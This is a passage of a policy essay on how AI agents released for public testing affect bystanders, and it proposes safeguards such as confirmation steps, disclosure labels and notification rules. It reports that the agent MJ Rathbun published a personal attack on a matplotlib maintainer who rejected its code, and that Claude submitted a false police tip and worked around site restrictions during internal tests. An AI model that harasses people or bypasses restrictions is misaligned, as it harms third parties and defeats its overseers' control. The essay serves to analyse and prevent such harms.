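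Some of these safeguards also protected other people. Asking the user to confirm an email before it is sent can protect the recipient as well as the sender. OpenAI trained Operator to decline to make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job application, which mainly protects the applicant. OpenAI also worked with businesses whose sites the agent would use, such as Instacart and OpenTable.

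But neither announcement mentions the people who write to testers or who receive an agent's messages. Neither company asked testers to tell their correspondents about the agent, or gave those correspondents a way to report a mistake. Anthropic's warning about medical sites would have kept some private information about other people away from Claude, but an inbox can contain just as much, and Anthropic's own staff had found drafting email replies to be one of the promising uses.

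### OpenClaw and the matplotlib maintainer

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run themselves, with language models from whichever companies they like. It attracted many hobbyists in early 2026. Each owner describes their agent's personality in a plain text file, and the standard version of that file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. No company can choose who uses OpenClaw or withdraw a bad set-up from everyone who has copied it.

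In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. The task was labeled for newcomers, according to Willison (2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. Programmers download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), Shambaugh explains that the maintainers had been struggling with poor contributions from coding agents, so they required a human to show an understanding of any new code.

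The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking the developer. The agent had searched his earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. It later published an apology but left the post online.

Those events are well documented because they happened in public, but it is less clear how far a human was involved. The agent's owner came forward anonymously that month and called the project a "social experiment". In a statement that Shambaugh published in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the owner denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The owner's usual guidance was five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file described it as a programming god and encouraged it not to back down,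 but the file also had a rule against being nasty and no instruction to attack people.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an agent. The code, the attack and the apology all appeared within 59 hours of continuous activity, and he thought a person could not have researched and written the long posts so quickly. But nobody can check the owner's identity or account of events, and the owner could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours. The owner's statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", though "did" is probably a slip for "did not".

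His estimate seems reasonable, and he lists the evidence against it. He also argues that how independently the agent acted matters little to the rest of us, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. The agent's independence does matter for prevention, because a confirmation step could stop an agent that attacks someone on its own but not an owner who wants the attack.

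The owner left the agent running for six days after the attack, and Shambaugh had to ask an anonymous stranger to shut it down. Tesla, by comparison, withdrew its false-braking update within hours. The owner had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A second AI failure then affected Shambaugh when a reporter covering the case used AI-fabricated quotations, according to The Shamblog.

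### Tests on real websites without volunteers

A company can test an agent itself before release, but the test can still affect outsiders if it uses real websites. In July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July Claude filled in the form there and indicated it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

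The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. The practical harm was small, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or raised a family's hopes.

Anthropic published a report on this and other incidents two days later. In one of them, a model submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task. The company notified the government agencies involved, briefed the White House and began changing its training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according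 to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic explained its actions much better than the owner of MJ Rathbun did. But cutting off web access suggests that at least some of these tests never needed real sites. Anthropic argued when it launched the browser pilot that internal testing can't reproduce the full complexity of how people browse. That is a fair argument for some tests, but engineers can check whether an agent stops before submitting a form by giving it a copy of the form. Websites are far easier to copy than a city's traffic, so AI companies have less excuse than carmakers for testing early versions on the public.

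### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Agents also affect the owners of the websites they use, and one of the largest, Amazon, went to court. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026), the companies' public dispute began in November 2025. Amazon won an injunction against the assistant in March 2026, but the courts had put it on hold by early April. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August.

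The judges' reasoning depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the federal law against hacking applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges considered the assistant a tool, not a person. Comet runs on the customer's machine and loads Amazon's pages there. It sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, and Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

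The court also thought that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Supporters of public betas make a similar argument. Civil liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

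Rijo slightly overstates the ruling in saying that websites now face agents that "no statute" lets them keep out. The ruling concerned a temporary order, and the case has gone back to the lower court. The result also depended on where the browser ran, so a site might have a better claim against an agent like OpenAI's Operator, which used a remote browser. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service.

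The ruling treats the user somewhat like a driver under Level 2, as the person responsible for what the software does. But it covers only access to computers and doesn't decide who must pay when an agent harms somebody. As a bystander, Amazon can defend itself with engineers who look for agents and lawyers who enforce its terms, but a volunteer who runs a small forum has neither.

### How the danger differs from that on the road

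Agents usually do much less damage than cars. If an agent orders the wrong groceries, the shop may take them back, and a user can often recover deleted emails. Other harm is permanent. A client can't undo the leak of her salary to an attacker, and copies of a false accusation may survive long after its author withdraws it.

Victims of an agent have a harder time finding out what happened than victims of a car crash. A pedestrian may not know that the Tesla that hit her was on FSD, but she knows that a car hit her, and investigators can check the car's data. Someone who gets an insulting email will probably blame the person whose name is at the bottom. The accountant's clients might only notice months later that a criminal knows where they work and what they earn, and they would have no way to connect this to an agent. Shambaugh's case was unusual because the agent attacked him in public and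 everyone could see it was an agent.

A single user can also affect a great many people. A car endangers only the people near it, but an agent that sends an email every 30 seconds will send 960 during its owner's eight-hour workday. If the template contains a wrong price, all 960 emails will have gone out with it before the owner gets home.

Agents are much easier to supervise in one respect, though, because they can wait for approval. The owner of a Tesla may have less than two seconds to stop it from hitting a pedestrian, and the car can't safely pause in the middle of a junction to ask for permission. An agent can stop before it sends an email and wait until the next morning if necessary. So a company that releases an unfinished agent can protect people outside the test in a way that no carmaker can.

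### Safeguards for people outside the test

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to ask the user before doing anything that affects someone else. Operator did this, and Anthropic's pilot did it before Claude published or bought something or shared personal data. Since the full release in 2026, Claude in Chrome has by default acted without asking if a separate program classifies the action as safe and in line with the user's request. Users can switch this off.

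Anthropic has a decent argument for the change. People who have to approve every click soon stop reading, much as drivers learned to nudge the wheel when Autopilot reminded them, and the program doesn't have this problem. The attack rates are also far lower than in the pilot. But an action can match the user's request and still do wrong to someone else. MJ Rathbun's owner sometimes told the agent to respond however it wanted, and an attack on Shambaugh arguably fits that request.

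Companies could divide the job of approving an agent's actions between the program and the user. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and only five of them send, publish or delete something that matters to other people, the program could approve the other 195. The user would be more likely to read the requests properly with only five to review.

A disclosure label on a message could warn the recipient that software wrote it, so that she would check a surprising request before acting on it. However, MJ Rathbun was openly an agent, and this didn't help Shambaugh find out who was responsible for it. A useful label would include a way to reach a human who can stop the agent. Even this label wouldn't help the accountant's clients, who never receive a message from the agent.

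Bystanders would need someone to tell them about an agent's mistake. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that accepts reports from anyone. Such a collection can record what people notice, but it will miss most private leaks. Reports from users won't fill the gap, because they have the same selection bias as reports from FSD testers, and users often don't see the harm either.

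The company running an agent may have records showing exactly whose messages the agent forwarded and to whom, so it could write to those people. Tesla, by contrast, has no way to contact a cyclist whom one of its cars narrowly missed. A rule could set a deadline for notifying people affected by an agent, such as the five days that carmakers get for their most urgent crash reports. The rule would have to allow for users' privacy. Operator, for example, let users delete their browsing data and past conversations, which could also erase the evidence of a leak.

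Websites could also publish a signal that bars agents or lets them read pages but not post or submit forms. Matplotlib already had a written policy that required a human for new code, but the agent MJ Rathbun submitted its code anyway. A company can build its own agents to obey such signals, and can block some sites without waiting for one. Anthropic's pilot blocked Claude from sites with financial services and pirated content, and police tip lines would be easy to add.

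But a large shop could also use the signal to shut out shopping tools it doesn't like, which is the loss of consumer choice that worried the Ninth Circuit. One compromise would be to let sites refuse agents that post or submit forms, but not agents that buy something for a customer who has approved the order. Hobbyists could still change their agents to ignore the signal, so a small project would also need a quick way to have a misbehaving account suspended.
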